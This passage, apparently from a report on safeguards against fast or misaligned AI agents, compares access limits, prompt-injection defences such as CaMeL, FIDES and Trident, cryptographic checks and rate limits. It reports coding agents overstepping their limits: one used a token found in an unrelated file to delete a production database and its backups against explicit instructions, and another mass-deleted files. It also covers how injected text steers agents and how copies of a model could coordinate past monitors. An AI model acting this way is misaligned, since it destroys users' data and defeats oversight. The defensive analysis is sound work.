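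Now suppose an engineer saves a copy of the maintenance key in a settings file on the test server. This adds one row to the table, from the test server to the maintenance key, and opens a path:

agent's account → test server → maintenance key → production server → deletion of the customer database

If each of the four steps takes 15 minutes at v = 1, the agent needs an hour. A company that notices the first step at once and needs 20 minutes to stop the agent can respond in time only up to v = 3. At v = 100 the agent needs 36 seconds. The database was safe at any speed before the engineer saved the key, but now its safety depends on whether the company can stop the agent in time. The backup store is still out of reach, because nothing on the path leads to the backup key.

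MalwareTech describes company networks in which support staff use powerful accounts to log in to ordinary employees' computers, leaving behind credentials that an intruder can reuse. Other networks use the same administrator password on every machine, or keep passwords in configuration files. MalwareTech argues that in most networks, a short script could get from one infected computer to control of the whole network without any AI. Removing the exposed credentials would stop both the script and a slow human intruder.

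The table also has to include permissions to change permissions. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) points out that whether a user could ever open a file also depends on whether that user could change the list of people allowed to open it, and on who could change the rules for changing that list. An agent that manages employees' accounts may have few permissions of its own and still be able to reach nearly everything.

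### Least privilege, fail-safe defaults and complete mediation

The same paper lists eight design principles for protecting information, three of which directly concern reachability. *Least privilege* means giving every program and user only the privileges needed for the job. In the example, the maintenance key would open only the part of the production server that needs maintenance, so nobody could use a leaked copy to delete the database. Saltzer and Schroeder add that least privilege makes misuse easier to investigate, because fewer programs could have been responsible.

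A system with *fail-safe defaults* refuses access unless someone has granted it, rather than allowing everything except a list of forbidden actions. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* illustrates the idea with a store's emergency exit, which outsiders cannot use to enter and insiders may use only in an emergency. If an administrator using fail-safe defaults forgets to permit a legitimate action, a user soon complains. With a list of forbidden actions, an administrator may forget to include a dangerous one, and nobody may notice until an adversary tries it. A faster adversary tries more actions in the same period and so finds the omission sooner. A list of forbidden actions can therefore be speed-dependent even if the system enforces every item perfectly.

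*Complete mediation* means that the system checks every access to every object before allowing it, including during startup, recovery and maintenance. A program that examines only a sample of actions, or examines them all a minute later, is a monitor, and its value depends on how much the agent can do before someone responds. When the check comes first, a faster agent reaches it sooner but still has to pass it. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of systems that save time by remembering the results of earlier checks, because the permission may have changed since.

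### Isolation, separation of duties and backups

Saltzer and Schroeder define *complete isolation* as separation into compartments with no flow of information or control between them. In the table, everything an isolated agent can reach would lead only to other things inside its compartment. Few useful jobs allow complete isolation. A weaker arrangement, which they call confinement, lets a program use data but not release it. For example, a hospital might let an agent analyze patient records on a machine with no outside connection. The AI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 started in a test environment, so an analyst should check the actual connections instead of assuming that a test environment is isolated.

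*Separation of duties* divides the authority for an action between two holders. Saltzer and Schroeder compare it to a bank's safe-deposit box, which opens only with two keys. When different people hold the keys, no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open the box. If deleting the customer database required a second key held by another employee, the maintenance key on the test server would no longer be enough to delete it.

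Backups that the agent cannot alter limit the harm from deleting the original data, but they do not prevent the deletion. In the example, the agent can still use the maintenance key to interrupt the company's business, but the company permanently loses only what it recorded after the last backup. This protection disappears if the permission to delete the data also covers the backups.

### Two accidental deletions

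On 24 April 2026, PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, lost its production database, the live one its customers use. According to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, a single command from a coding agent deleted both the database and the backups stored with it. The agent, Cursor running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of a system for testing.

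According to the account on bubbles.town, the agent ran into a credential that did not match and decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It used a token (a credential for programs) that it had found in a file unrelated to its task. Someone had created the token to add and remove web domains, but Railway also accepted it for deleting production volumes. Railway kept each volume's backups inside the volume, so the deletion erased them too.

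| What made the loss possible | Limit that would have changed the outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent could read a file containing the token | Keep credentials where the agent cannot read them | No deletion |
| The token worked for volumes as well as domains | Issue a token for domains only | No deletion |
| The token worked in production | Issue a token for staging only | Loss of test data at most |
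| Deleting the volume also deleted its backups | Keep backups under a separate account | Deletion, then recovery from a recent copy |

Any one of the first three limits would have kept the agent away from the production database. A human reviewer would have had almost no chance of stopping the deletion. In the incident that OpenAI disclosed in September, a person began reviewing three minutes after the monitor's alert. If a monitor had flagged the PocketOS deletion the moment it began, a reviewer who responded that quickly would still have started 171 seconds after the deletion finished.

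Mallett (2026) reports in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* that the agent also had written instructions not to take destructive or irreversible actions without explicit permission. It later listed the rules it had broken. Such an instruction is speed-invariant, because an agent can ignore it as easily at v = 1 as at v = 100, but it is not an access limit, and it did not protect the database. The outage lasted 30 hours. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, said that three months of reservations were gone, although Mallett reports that the company recovered its data two days later.

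In September 2026, *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that another coding agent, Claude Code, had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds, or more than 450 a second, far too many for anyone to follow on a screen. Coding agents often run under the account of the person who starts them and can then delete whatever that person can. Running the agent under a separate account, with write access only to a copy of the project, would have confined the damage to the copy.

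Both were mistakes, but an access limit would work the same way against a misaligned agent, because it does not depend on why the agent acts.

### What strict limits cost in useful work

Least privilege is hard to apply to an AI agent because often nobody knows what access the job requires until the agent is partway through it. The best measurements of how much this hinders agents' work come from research on *prompt injection*, in which an outsider hides malicious instructions in an email, web page or document that an agent will read.

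The best-known strict design is CaMeL, from 2025. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works:

1. A *privileged* model sees the user's request but none of the outside data. It writes a program that sets out every step in advance.
2. A *quarantined* model reads the emails and documents and extracts information from them. It has no tools, so it cannot act.
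3. An interpreter runs the program, keeps track of where each piece of information came from, and checks every action against a security policy before carrying it out.

Text in an email can change a value or determine which of the program's existing branches the agent follows, but it cannot add a new step. The set of possible actions is fixed before the agent reads anything from outside, so the speed at which malicious text arrives makes no difference.

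The adversary in this research is whoever wrote the malicious text. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, state that CaMeL and similar designs treat the model that writes the plan as trusted. A misaligned planner could write a harmful program, and only the policy checks could block it. The results are therefore better evidence about the drawbacks of strict limits than about how well those limits would contain a misaligned agent.

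FIDES, a Microsoft design, takes a more flexible approach. It labels all data as trusted or untrusted and hides the untrusted parts from the planning model. The planner may choose to look at them, but afterwards it loses the right to take most consequential actions. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, tested it on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, using the model GPT-4o. No real attack succeeded with the policies in force. Without any attack, however, FIDES completed far fewer tasks than an unrestricted agent:

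| Type of task | Unrestricted agent | FIDES | Tasks whose steps depend on what the agent reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 59.0% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 41.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 52.5% | 43.8% |
| Messaging (Slack) | 93.3% | 47.6% | 42.9% |

The losses are largest where the agent's steps most often depend on what it reads. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to open a file and follow its instructions, which the policy is meant to prevent. The travel result came instead from GPT-4o handling the hidden data badly. With the stronger model o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

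*Trident* (2026) compares several designs on the same tasks. In Progent, a model writes a list of permissions from the user's request and updates it as results arrive. Trident's own design uses three separate models for planning, reading and writing policies, and a fixed program checks all their outputs. The attack figures assume a user who approves every request.

| Design | Tasks completed, GPT-4.1 | Tasks completed, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Successful attacks, GPT-4.1 | Approval requests per attacked run, GPT-4.1 |
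|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 82.5% | 86.6% | 34.1% | none |
| CaMeL | 42.3% | 46.4% | 0.0% | none |
| FIDES | 25.8% | 38.1% | 0.1% | none |
| FIDES with approvals | 50.5% | 84.5% | 3.1% | 0.65 |
| Progent | 76.3% | 83.5% | 4.6% | 1.27 |
| Trident | 68.0% | 79.4% | 0.1% | 0.55 |

CaMeL and the plain version of FIDES lose roughly half or more of the agent's useful work. The other three designs lose less, partly because they can ask a person for help, which takes up human attention. With GPT-4.1, Trident costs 12 cents per run, compared with 1.2 cents for the unprotected agent.

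Fixed plans do worst when the next step depends on something the agent has yet to read. Only 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks are like this. Trident's designers wrote 45 new tasks, 43 of which take part of the plan from an email or document, and CaMeL completed only 7% to 9% of them. In nearly half of CaMeL's runs with GPT-4.1, its policy blocked a harmless action because the action depended on untrusted text. The new tasks probably overstate how often this weakness arises in practice, because Trident's own designers wrote them to expose it. Still, *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that most defenses cannot support tasks in which the agent has to decide its next step from what it reads.

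*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) is more favorable, describing CaMeL's task performance as comparable to an unprotected agent's. How close the two are depends heavily on the model. Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo for teams of agents and found that CaMeL cut GPT-4.1's completion rate from 78.4% to 38.1%, close to the result in *Trident*, but cut the newer GPT-5.5's only from 86.6% to 73.2%. On a separate set of industrial maintenance tasks, GPT-5.5's rate fell from 87.5% to 82.1%, while Claude Fable 5's fell from 88.4% to 67.0%. The performance loss is shrinking as models improve at planning ahead, although not for every model.

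Agents that operate a computer through its screen face a harder version of the problem because they normally look at the screen before every click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had a planner write responses to everything it thought might appear. The average plan contained about 40 branches, compared with about four for AgentDojo tasks. The paper reports that the design retains up to 57% of a frontier model's performance, counting a task as complete if any of five attempts succeeded. In a single attempt, the restricted agent completed 28% of the 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without restrictions.

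Kolluri and colleagues argue that comparisons like these use the wrong baseline, because companies seldom let an unprotected agent take consequential actions freely. Products such as GitHub Copilot ask the user first. The researchers therefore counted the tasks each agent could finish without asking anyone, and by this measure access limits increased the amount of work an agent could do alone. With the model o3-mini, an ordinary agent that had to ask before every consequential action finished 24.3% of the AgentDojo tasks unaided. FIDES finished 50.1%, and Prudentia, a version of FIDES whose planner takes the policies into account, finished 59.1%.

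This is the more relevant comparison for a company that would otherwise rely on human approval. However, the policies replace approval only as a defense against outsiders, and Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that the policies do not catch the model's own errors. A mistake like the one at PocketOS could pass such a check because no outsider's text prompted it. Fewer approvals also raise the agent's effective speed factor, which makes the remaining monitors less useful.

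### Harm with permissions the job requires

The main objection to relying on access limits is that an agent can do harm with the permissions its job requires. An agent that pays suppliers can pay the wrong ones, and a database administrator's agent has to be able to delete records, so it can delete ones that should be kept. If the harmful action is also part of the job, an access limit can't block the harm without also blocking the work.

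The coding agent in the earlier example faces fewer limits than its table shows. The production server will eventually run the code the agent writes, so a complete table would include a path from the code repository to the server through whoever installs new versions. The company can put a reviewer or an automatic test on that path, but it cannot remove the path and still use the agent's code.

The prompt-injection experiments show the same problem. Foerster and colleagues found that an outsider who controls part of the screen can mislead the agent into taking a harmful branch that its own plan already contains. Against Trident, only one of 909 attacks on AgentDojo succeeded with gpt-oss-120b. In that attack, the attacker told the agent to visit a web page, which the policy allowed during any task. Costa and colleagues describe a banking task in which the agent was supposed to change the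 user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. It changed the password because one amount was large, without reading what the payment was for. FIDES would have blocked the change if the agent had read that untrusted description first, but allowed it because the agent had looked only at trusted data. The policy checks where the agent's information came from and has no way to check whether the agent's judgment is sound.

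When an agent is permitted to take the harmful action, the defender must rely on other safeguards, many of which depend on speed. Narrower tasks, divided authority and reversible actions can each reduce how much harm the agent can still do.

### Narrower tasks

A company can give an agent permissions for one task rather than a whole job. *Trident* gives the example of a user who asks an agent to deal with a caterer's email about a company event and pay the invoice. An administrator's general policy allows payments of up to $5,000 to any of three approved vendors. For this task, a model that never sees the email narrows the policy to a single payment. The account number comes from the company's vendor records, so the email can influence which approved vendor receives the money but cannot add a new account.

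The limit on the number of payments matters more as the agent gets faster. Suppose a misaligned agent at v = 1 makes one $5,000 payment an hour for an eight-hour night. With a cap on each payment but not on the total, it can misdirect $40,000, or $4 million at v = 100. If the task allows only one payment, the loss is at most $5,000 at any speed. A cap on each action is therefore speed-dependent when the harm accumulates, while a cap on the total is speed-invariant. A cap on the total for each task loses this advantage if the agent can start new tasks for itself, since each would come with a new allowance.

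Trident also limits how much untrusted text can influence the plan. The program that checks the models' outputs counts the bits of information that reach the planner. If the total is n bits, an attacker can choose among at most 2ⁿ courses of action. The designers proved this bound and checked the proof by computer. A typical run on the new tasks used roughly 24 to 36 bits, which allows between 17 million and 69 billion courses of action, so the bound alone gives little protection. The administrator's policy protects the user, because every action in any of those courses has to pass it.

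Narrowing works less well as the user leaves more of the task open. Trident completed 54% to 74% of the new tasks while under attack, depending on the model, and asked for approval about once per run. When the user approved everything, at most 4.8% of attacks succeeded overall, but 14% to 28% succeeded on the few requests that amounted to "do what this email says". In those cases, the malicious instructions look just like the ones the user wanted followed. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) concludes that such ambiguous cases are unavoidable and that people will have to settle them.

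### Divided authority

Another option is to divide a job among several agents so that none can complete a harmful action alone. One agent might read customer records while another sends email, so leaking the records would require both. This adds protection only if the first agent cannot control the second.

Peters-Gill and colleagues show how easily that condition fails. When CaMeL protected each agent in a team individually, some attacks still worked because text that one agent had treated as untrusted reached the next as a trusted instruction. They also proved that, under mild assumptions, if any tool returns untrusted data, no team of two or more agents can guarantee the property that CaMeL guarantees for one agent. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded against unprotected teams and 0.2% against teams of individually protected agents. When the researchers made the agents pass instructions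 and data through separate channels, no attacks succeeded.

Dividing authority among agents may not contain a misaligned one, because the others in its team may be copies of the same model. Saltzer and Schroeder's two keys protect a box because one dishonest holder cannot open it alone. If both holders pursue the same unintended aim and can coordinate, the analyst should treat them as a single agent with the permissions of both, and start the reachability procedure with both accounts. Divided authority is a more convincing safeguard when the other holder is a person or a simple program with fixed rules, although using a person brings back the delay of human approval.

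### Reversible actions

A company can also let an agent take harmful actions but make sure that someone can undo them. A system might mark records as deleted and keep them for a month, or save the old version of every file an agent changes. As long as the agent does not have permission to empty the archive, it cannot permanently destroy the archived data, however fast it acts.

Temporary harm can still be serious. PocketOS recovered its data, but car rental companies spent a weekend without access to their bookings. Repairs may also take longer when the agent is faster, since an agent that alters records a hundred times as fast leaves up to a hundred times as many to check. Slow damage can be worse than fast damage because backups expire. If an agent corrupts records gradually and nobody notices for two months, a company that keeps its backups for one month has no clean copy left.

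Some actions cannot be undone. A company cannot recall confidential data that has reached an outsider, and it may never recover a payment to a stranger's account. An access limit can prevent these harms by blocking the action, but an agent cannot answer customers without sending messages or pay invoices without moving money.

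## Authentication and cryptographic checks

An access limit can be no stronger than the check used to identify the requester. In the coding agent example, the production server grants access to anyone who presents the maintenance key. A computer applies checks like this before it grants a request, so a fast adversary has no delay to exploit. Speed can still help, because a faster adversary can make more guesses.

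### What each check proves

A *password* proves that whoever entered it knows a secret, while a *one-time code*, such as the six digits a bank sends to a customer's phone, proves control of the device that received or generated it. *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's login standard SP 800-63B, does not class either as resistant to phishing, because a fraudster can trick someone into revealing them.

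A program can prove to a server that it has a *secret key*, which is a long random number, without revealing the key. The server sends a fresh random number, and the program sends back the result of a calculation that combines this number with the key. The server then checks the result using its own copy of the key. An eavesdropper can't reuse the result because the server sends a different number next time.

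A *digital signature* uses a pair of keys. The signer uses a private key to compute the signature from the message, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that someone with access to the private key signed exactly this message. If an adversary then changes even one character, the check fails.

### The chance that repeated guesses succeed

Suppose each guess at a secret succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. A single guess fails with probability 1 − p, and n guesses all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

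1 − (1 − p)^n.

When this chance is small, it is close to n × p. Speed enters through n. An adversary that makes r guesses a second at v = 1 makes n = r × v × T guesses in a period of T seconds, so the check holds with probability

S(v) = (1 − p)^(r × v × T).

For any p above zero, this falls towards zero as v rises. A defender can keep the fall negligible by making p extremely small or by capping n.

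The formula assumes that attempts are independent. It also applies to a monitor that misses some attempts at random, but not to an adversary that submits the same forged signature a thousand times, because the check rejects that signature every time. Against a fixed secret, an adversary that never repeats a guess has a slightly higher chance of success than the formula gives. With N equally likely secrets, its chance after n guesses is n/N.

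### Long keys hold by margin

A 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values, or about 3.4 × 10^38. An adversary that tries 10^12 keys a second needs about 5 × 10^18 years on average to find the right one, about 400 million times the age of the universe. At v = 1,000, the search still takes about 5 × 10^15 years.

Each additional bit doubles the number of possible keys. Ten extra bits multiply that number by 1,024, which offsets a thousandfold increase in an attacker's guessing speed, and 30 extra bits offset a billionfold increase. Longer keys require very little extra computation from the defender, whereas few guards could respond a thousand times sooner.

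If a 128-bit key is truly random and guessing is the best available attack, the adversary's chance of finding it within a year is about 1 in 10^19 at v = 1 and 1 in 10^13 at v = 1,000,000. S(v) falls so little that the key is speed-invariant up to v = 1,000,000, even if the tolerance ε is one in a trillion.

### Short codes hold only with a cap

A six-digit code has a million possibilities. With unlimited tries, an adversary making ten a second at v = 1 finds a fixed code in about 14 hours on average. At v = 1,000, this takes 50 seconds. If the system locks the adversary out after ten tries, the adversary succeeds with probability 1 in 100,000 at any speed.

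The table gives the adversary's chance of success within one hour, at the same guessing rates as before.

| Speed factor v | Six-digit code, no limit | Six-digit code, ten tries | 128-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6% | 0.001% | about 1 in 10^23 |
| 10 | 36% | 0.001% | about 1 in 10^22 |
| 100 | 100% | 0.001% | about 1 in 10^21 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 0.001% | about 1 in 10^20 |

One-time codes also expire, but they still need a cap on guesses. NIST gives users ten minutes to complete a login with a code sent to a separate device. Without a cap, an adversary making ten guesses a second could try 6,000 of the million possible codes in that time, for a 0.6% chance of success. An adversary more than 167 times faster (v > 167) could try them all before the code expired.

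NIST requires a limit on consecutive failed attempts for passwords, and for codes sent to a separate device if they are shorter than 64 bits. (A six-digit code is about 20 bits.) Requesting a new code does not reset the count, so an adversary can't get more tries that way. The current edition of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) allows no more than 100 consecutive failures, according to a summary by the identity-software company Avatier. An adversary with 100 tries has a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing a six-digit code.

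The limit counts *consecutive* failures. If the count restarts whenever the real user logs in, and that happens once a day, an adversary could make 99 guesses a day, or about 36,000 a year. Against codes that keep changing, that gives a 3.5% chance of success over the year. This is far worse than 1 in 10,000, but it depends on how often the user logs in, not on the adversary's speed.

The cap applies to each account separately. With ten tries on each of 100,000 accounts, an adversary has a 63% chance of guessing at least one code. If the goal is to prevent a break-in to any account, speed matters again until the adversary has used up its tries on every account. A code is usually required along with a password, so the adversary would need the passwords too.

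Caps on failed attempts let an adversary lock out the real user by failing deliberately. In *ACSP Suggestion 2020.16* (2020), an anonymous customer asked ARIN, which allocates internet addresses in North America, to stop locking accounts after only five failures and to move closer to NIST's upper limit. A fast adversary can lock many accounts before anyone responds, so a cap creates a speed-dependent risk of lockouts even though its protection against break-ins is speed-invariant.

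### Passwords and approval prompts

People do not choose passwords at random, so an adversary tries the common ones first. A cap of 100 tries does not protect a password that is among the first 100 guesses. NIST requires systems to reject any new password that appears on a list of common and compromised ones. The list should include the passwords that attackers are likely to try before they reach the cap. NIST adds that a much longer list has little further benefit, because the cap stops attackers before they get to the extra passwords.

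A cap also works only while the guesses pass through the defender's system. A thief with a copy of the password file can guess on other machines, limited only by their speed. At 10^12 guesses a second, finding a password of eight random lowercase letters takes about a tenth of a second on average. Finding one of 15 letters, the minimum length NIST sets for a password used on its own, takes about 27 years, or about ten days at v = 1,000.

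NIST requires systems to store passwords only in scrambled form, using a calculation that makes each guess take a lot of computing. It recommends increasing the amount of computing as computers get faster. If each guess takes a thousand times as much computing, a thousandfold speed-up cancels out that increase. NIST also recommends scrambling the passwords again with a secret key, stored separately. Someone who stole the scrambled passwords would then have to find that key as well, which would give even short passwords the safety margin of a long key.

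Repeated attempts can get past checks that rely on a person's approval, as well as passwords. Some systems used to send a login request to the user's phone and ask the user to confirm that two codes matched. NIST no longer accepts this method, because attackers sent requests until the user approved one to make them stop. If a user had a 1% chance of wrongly approving each request, the chance of approving at least one in a hundred would be 63%. The true figure could be higher, because annoyance makes the user more likely to approve each new request. NIST now requires the user to transfer the code from one device to the other, and recommends limiting the number of prompts.

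### A valid signature does not make an action safe

All of these checks verify something about a secret or a device, and none of them examines what the requester intends to do. Suppose a company's servers install only software that carries the company's signature, and a coding agent has permission to sign new versions. If the agent signs a program that deletes customer records, the servers will find the signature valid and install the program.

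A stolen key also passes every check, at v = 1 as easily as at v = 1,000, regardless of the key's length or the algorithm's strength. The PocketOS agent found a valid token, so a longer one would have made no difference.

The defender can cancel a stolen key, but this works only if it happens before the adversary does serious damage. If a company notices the theft at once and cancels the key an hour later, it stops an adversary that would need ten hours at v = 1 only if v is below 10. Keys that expire automatically limit the time available even if nobody notices the theft, but a fast adversary may need only a few seconds.

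Some companies keep signing keys in a separate hardware device that signs messages but never releases the key. An agent with access to the device can't copy the key, so the company can end the agent's ability to sign by cutting the connection. Until then, the agent can use the device to sign anything the device's rules permit. Cryptography does not help the company decide which requests the device should accept, which is again a matter of access limits.

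### A new algorithm can remove the margin

The arithmetic for long keys applies to an adversary who has to try them one by one. A better algorithm may avoid most of that work, which is a gain in capability rather than speed. Cryptographers measure a system's strength by the work that the best known attack requires. A system that takes 2^b steps to break has b bits of strength, and a speed-up of v removes log₂ v of them. A thousandfold speed-up removes about ten bits, but there is no similar limit on how many a new algorithm can remove.

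In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme that NIST was then considering as a future standard. The Hacker News (2026) gives Anthropic's estimates of the work needed to break each version of HAWK, and the last two columns are calculated from those estimates.

| Version | Work before | Work after | Bits removed | Speed factor with the same effect |
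|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 2^64 | 2^38 | 26 | 67 million |
| HAWK-512 | 2^150 | 2^108 | 42 | 4.4 trillion |
| HAWK-1024 | 2^288 | 2^182 | 106 | 8 × 10^31 |

At 10^12 steps a second, 2^64 steps take about seven months and 2^38 take less than a third of a second. The two larger versions are still impractical to break. CyberScoop reports that the attack halved HAWK's effective key strength, but these estimates show a smaller loss of 28% to 41% of the bits. Even so, longer keys would have removed much of HAWK's appeal. No production system used HAWK. Its designers withdrew it 17 hours after the public announcement, according to the newsletter qtonicquantum, although Anthropic had shown them the attack in June.

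Speed may have helped with the search for the attack. Mythos Preview, working as a team of agents with some help from a human researcher, took about 60 hours to develop and verify it. HAWK had been open to scrutiny since 2022 and had passed two rounds of expert review. Agents a hundred times slower would have needed about 250 days, still much less time than the experts had already had, so ability seems to have mattered more than speed. But in a fixed period of one month, only the faster agents would have found the attack, so the difference is an effect of speed under the definition.

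### The lattice results of November 2026

The results that Anthropic published on 30 November 2026 concern more important systems, those of lattice cryptography, which relies on hard problems about regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Two NIST standards use it to resist future quantum computers, which could break many older systems. The first, ML-KEM, lets computers agree on a secret key, and the second, ML-DSA, is a signature scheme. The Record's *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) reports that an internal version of Claude produced the results, which fill four papers. One describes a new quantum attack, and the other three support the security of lattice systems.

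ML-KEM and ML-DSA use *structured* lattices, whose regular algebraic pattern makes them efficient. The new attack exploits that pattern. It runs in *quasi-polynomial* time, n^O(log n), where n is the size of each structured block and the number of blocks is fixed. This grows far more slowly than an exponential such as 2^n, but it can be much larger when n is small.

Suppose an old attack takes 2^n steps and a new one takes 2^(20 × (log₂ n)²).

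| n | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^256 | 2^1,280 |
| 4,096 | 2^4,096 | 2^2,880 |
| 8,192 | 2^8,192 | 2^3,380 |

At n = 256 the new attack is useless, because it takes 2^1,024 times as long as the old one. At n = 4,096 it is far better. Doubling n from there adds 4,096 bits of strength against the old attack but only 500 against the new one. If attackers only guess faster, a defender can always restore the margin with a longer key, which takes little extra computation. Restoring it against an attack like this takes more computation, because each bit added to the key adds less strength.

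*Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a new panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), found that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA. It would take vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which are themselves far out of reach. Even against the smallest versions of the standards, it would take well over 2^1,000 quantum operations, and an adversary a billion times faster would reduce that exponent by only about 30. Both standards use n = 256 and gain strength by adding blocks rather than enlarging them, so the attack's slower growth in n does not apply directly to their larger versions.

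The panel nevertheless expects researchers to improve the attack in the near future, and says a key question is whether the improvements will make the standards easier to break. Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. The panel considers this and the supporting results meaningful evidence that unstructured systems are secure.

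CIRG recommends continuing the move to quantum-resistant cryptography, because quantum computers could break the older systems with far fewer resources. It advises users of the current standards to choose the highest security level they can, for the most margin. It also encourages combining systems that rely on different mathematics, so an adversary would have to break both. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, is less concerned about systems already in use and advises their operators to do nothing for now, because a mistake in a hurried change of keys is the greater risk.

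The panel also advises building systems in which operators can replace an algorithm quickly. NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) calls this ability crypto agility, and its definition includes keeping systems secure and running during the change. Unlike a longer key, agility is speed-dependent, because it helps only if the defender replaces the algorithm before an adversary finds and uses an attack. It also can't protect encrypted messages that an adversary has already copied.

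NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it had assessed the results Anthropic reported and "remains confident in the security of our post-quantum cryptography standards". It also urged organizations to "aggressively accelerate" their move to those standards, starting with high-risk systems. Soghoian (2026) writes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the agency will soon publish an earlier timetable for retiring the older standards.

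A day earlier, three US government bodies responsible for cybersecurity, ONCD, NSA and CISA, had disclosed in their *Joint Statement on Recent Advances in Cryptographic and Cybersecurity Capabilities* (2026) that AI companies had made discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". They saw no immediate and widespread threat and named no algorithms. Soghoian points out that NIST's statement does not appear to cover these unpublished discoveries. He also collects outside experts' guesses about which algorithms are affected. Several of the guesses involve elliptic curves, a family of older algorithms that much of the internet uses for signatures and for agreeing on keys. Until someone publishes the details, a company that relies on those curves can calculate its security margin against faster guessing but not against the new attacks.

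## Rate limits and waiting periods

A *waiting period* is an enforced delay between a request and its taking effect. A clock sets its length, so it does not shrink when the adversary speeds up. If it lasts for a time W, the condition for the defender to win the race becomes

W + P/v > D + R.

If W alone is longer than detection and reaction together, the defender has time to respond at every v. In the earlier example, a company that needed 20 minutes to stop an agent from deleting the customer database could respond in time only up to v = 3. If the production server waited half an hour before carrying out any deletion, and the company noticed the request at once, it would have ten minutes to spare at any speed.

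A *rate limit* caps how much an agent can do in a given time. It limits the loss while the defender is responding, but it doesn't give the defender more time to respond.

### The greatest loss before anyone responds

The basic formula is

greatest loss = permitted rate × response time.

Suppose a company caps an agent's payments at $500 an hour and needs 12 hours to notice and stop a misaligned agent. The company can lose at most $500 × 12 = $6,000, however fast the agent works. The table assumes an agent that misdirects $100 an hour at v = 1.

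| Speed factor v | Loss in 12 hours, no cap | Loss in 12 hours, $500 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,200 | $1,200 |
| 5 | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| 100 | $120,000 | $6,000 |
| 10,000 | $12 million | $6,000 |

Whether this cap is speed-invariant depends on the size of the loss it has to prevent. It prevents a loss of more than $6,000 at every v, as long as the response never takes more than 12 hours, but it prevents a loss of more than $5,000 only up to about v = 4.2.

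Many systems let an unused allowance build up, so that someone who has paid nothing for a while can pay several bills at once. *Lessons Not Learned* (Ahmadvand, Dobaczewski and Bouzerand, 2026) accounts for this in a study of *bridges*, which move digital money between blockchains (ledgers that many computers keep jointly). Its upper bound on a theft is the saved allowance plus the refill rate times the response time, or everything the bridge holds if that is less. If the saved allowance is $1 million, it refills at $1 million a day, and the response comes within an hour, a thief can take about $1.04 million. Nearly all of that is the saved allowance, so reducing the allowance would help far more than halving the response time, which would save only about $21,000.

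### Time locks on vaults

Bank vaults have had waiting periods since the nineteenth century. A time lock is a timer inside the vault door that keeps the door shut until a set hour, even if someone enters the correct combination. Banks adopted them so that robbers would gain nothing by kidnapping or torturing the people who knew the combination.

On 29 May 1875, a gang in Great Barrington, Massachusetts, took a banker's family hostage and demanded that he open the vault. The bank had installed a time lock only a few days earlier, and the gang left without harming the family. One failed robbery is little evidence of how often time locks work, but this lock worked because the robbers couldn't make it open early and would have had to wait until people were about.

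### Beanstalk: a theft in one transaction

Blockchain projects use similar delays. Many run on *smart contracts*, programs on a blockchain that can hold money, and let members vote on changes to those programs. Votes usually come with tokens that anyone can buy or borrow. A timelock delays an approved change before it takes effect, which gives the other members time to react.

Beanstalk, a project that issued a digital currency meant to be worth one US dollar, lost about $182 million in an attack on 17 April 2022. *SoK* (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks on such projects, puts the attacker's profit at around $76 million. Beanstalk's procedure for emergency changes required a 24-hour wait and a two-thirds vote, according to *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025).

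The attacker submitted a proposal, waited out the 24 hours, and then borrowed about $1 billion through a *flash loan*, which the borrower has to repay within the same transaction. The money bought enough votes to approve the proposal, which transferred Beanstalk's assets to the attacker. The loan, the vote, the theft and the repayment all happened in a single transaction of more than 20 operations.

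A blockchain carries out a transaction completely or not at all. The vote and the theft were in the same transaction, so even a response within a millisecond of the vote would have been too late. The attacker did not need to be fast, since the proposal had already been public for a day.

Beanstalk's waiting period came too early, before the attacker had borrowed any votes, and no delay followed the vote. Another project, Maker, had dealt with a similar danger two years earlier. *The Decentralized Financial Crisis* (2020) recounts that researchers warned Maker on 7 February 2020 that someone could seize control of it through a vote, and later explained that flash loans increased the risk. On 21 February, Maker announced that it had switched on a 24-hour delay. The same delay after Beanstalk's vote would have given its members a day to see that a stranger had approved the proposal with borrowed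 money, and to cancel it if they could.

### Someone has to look during the wait

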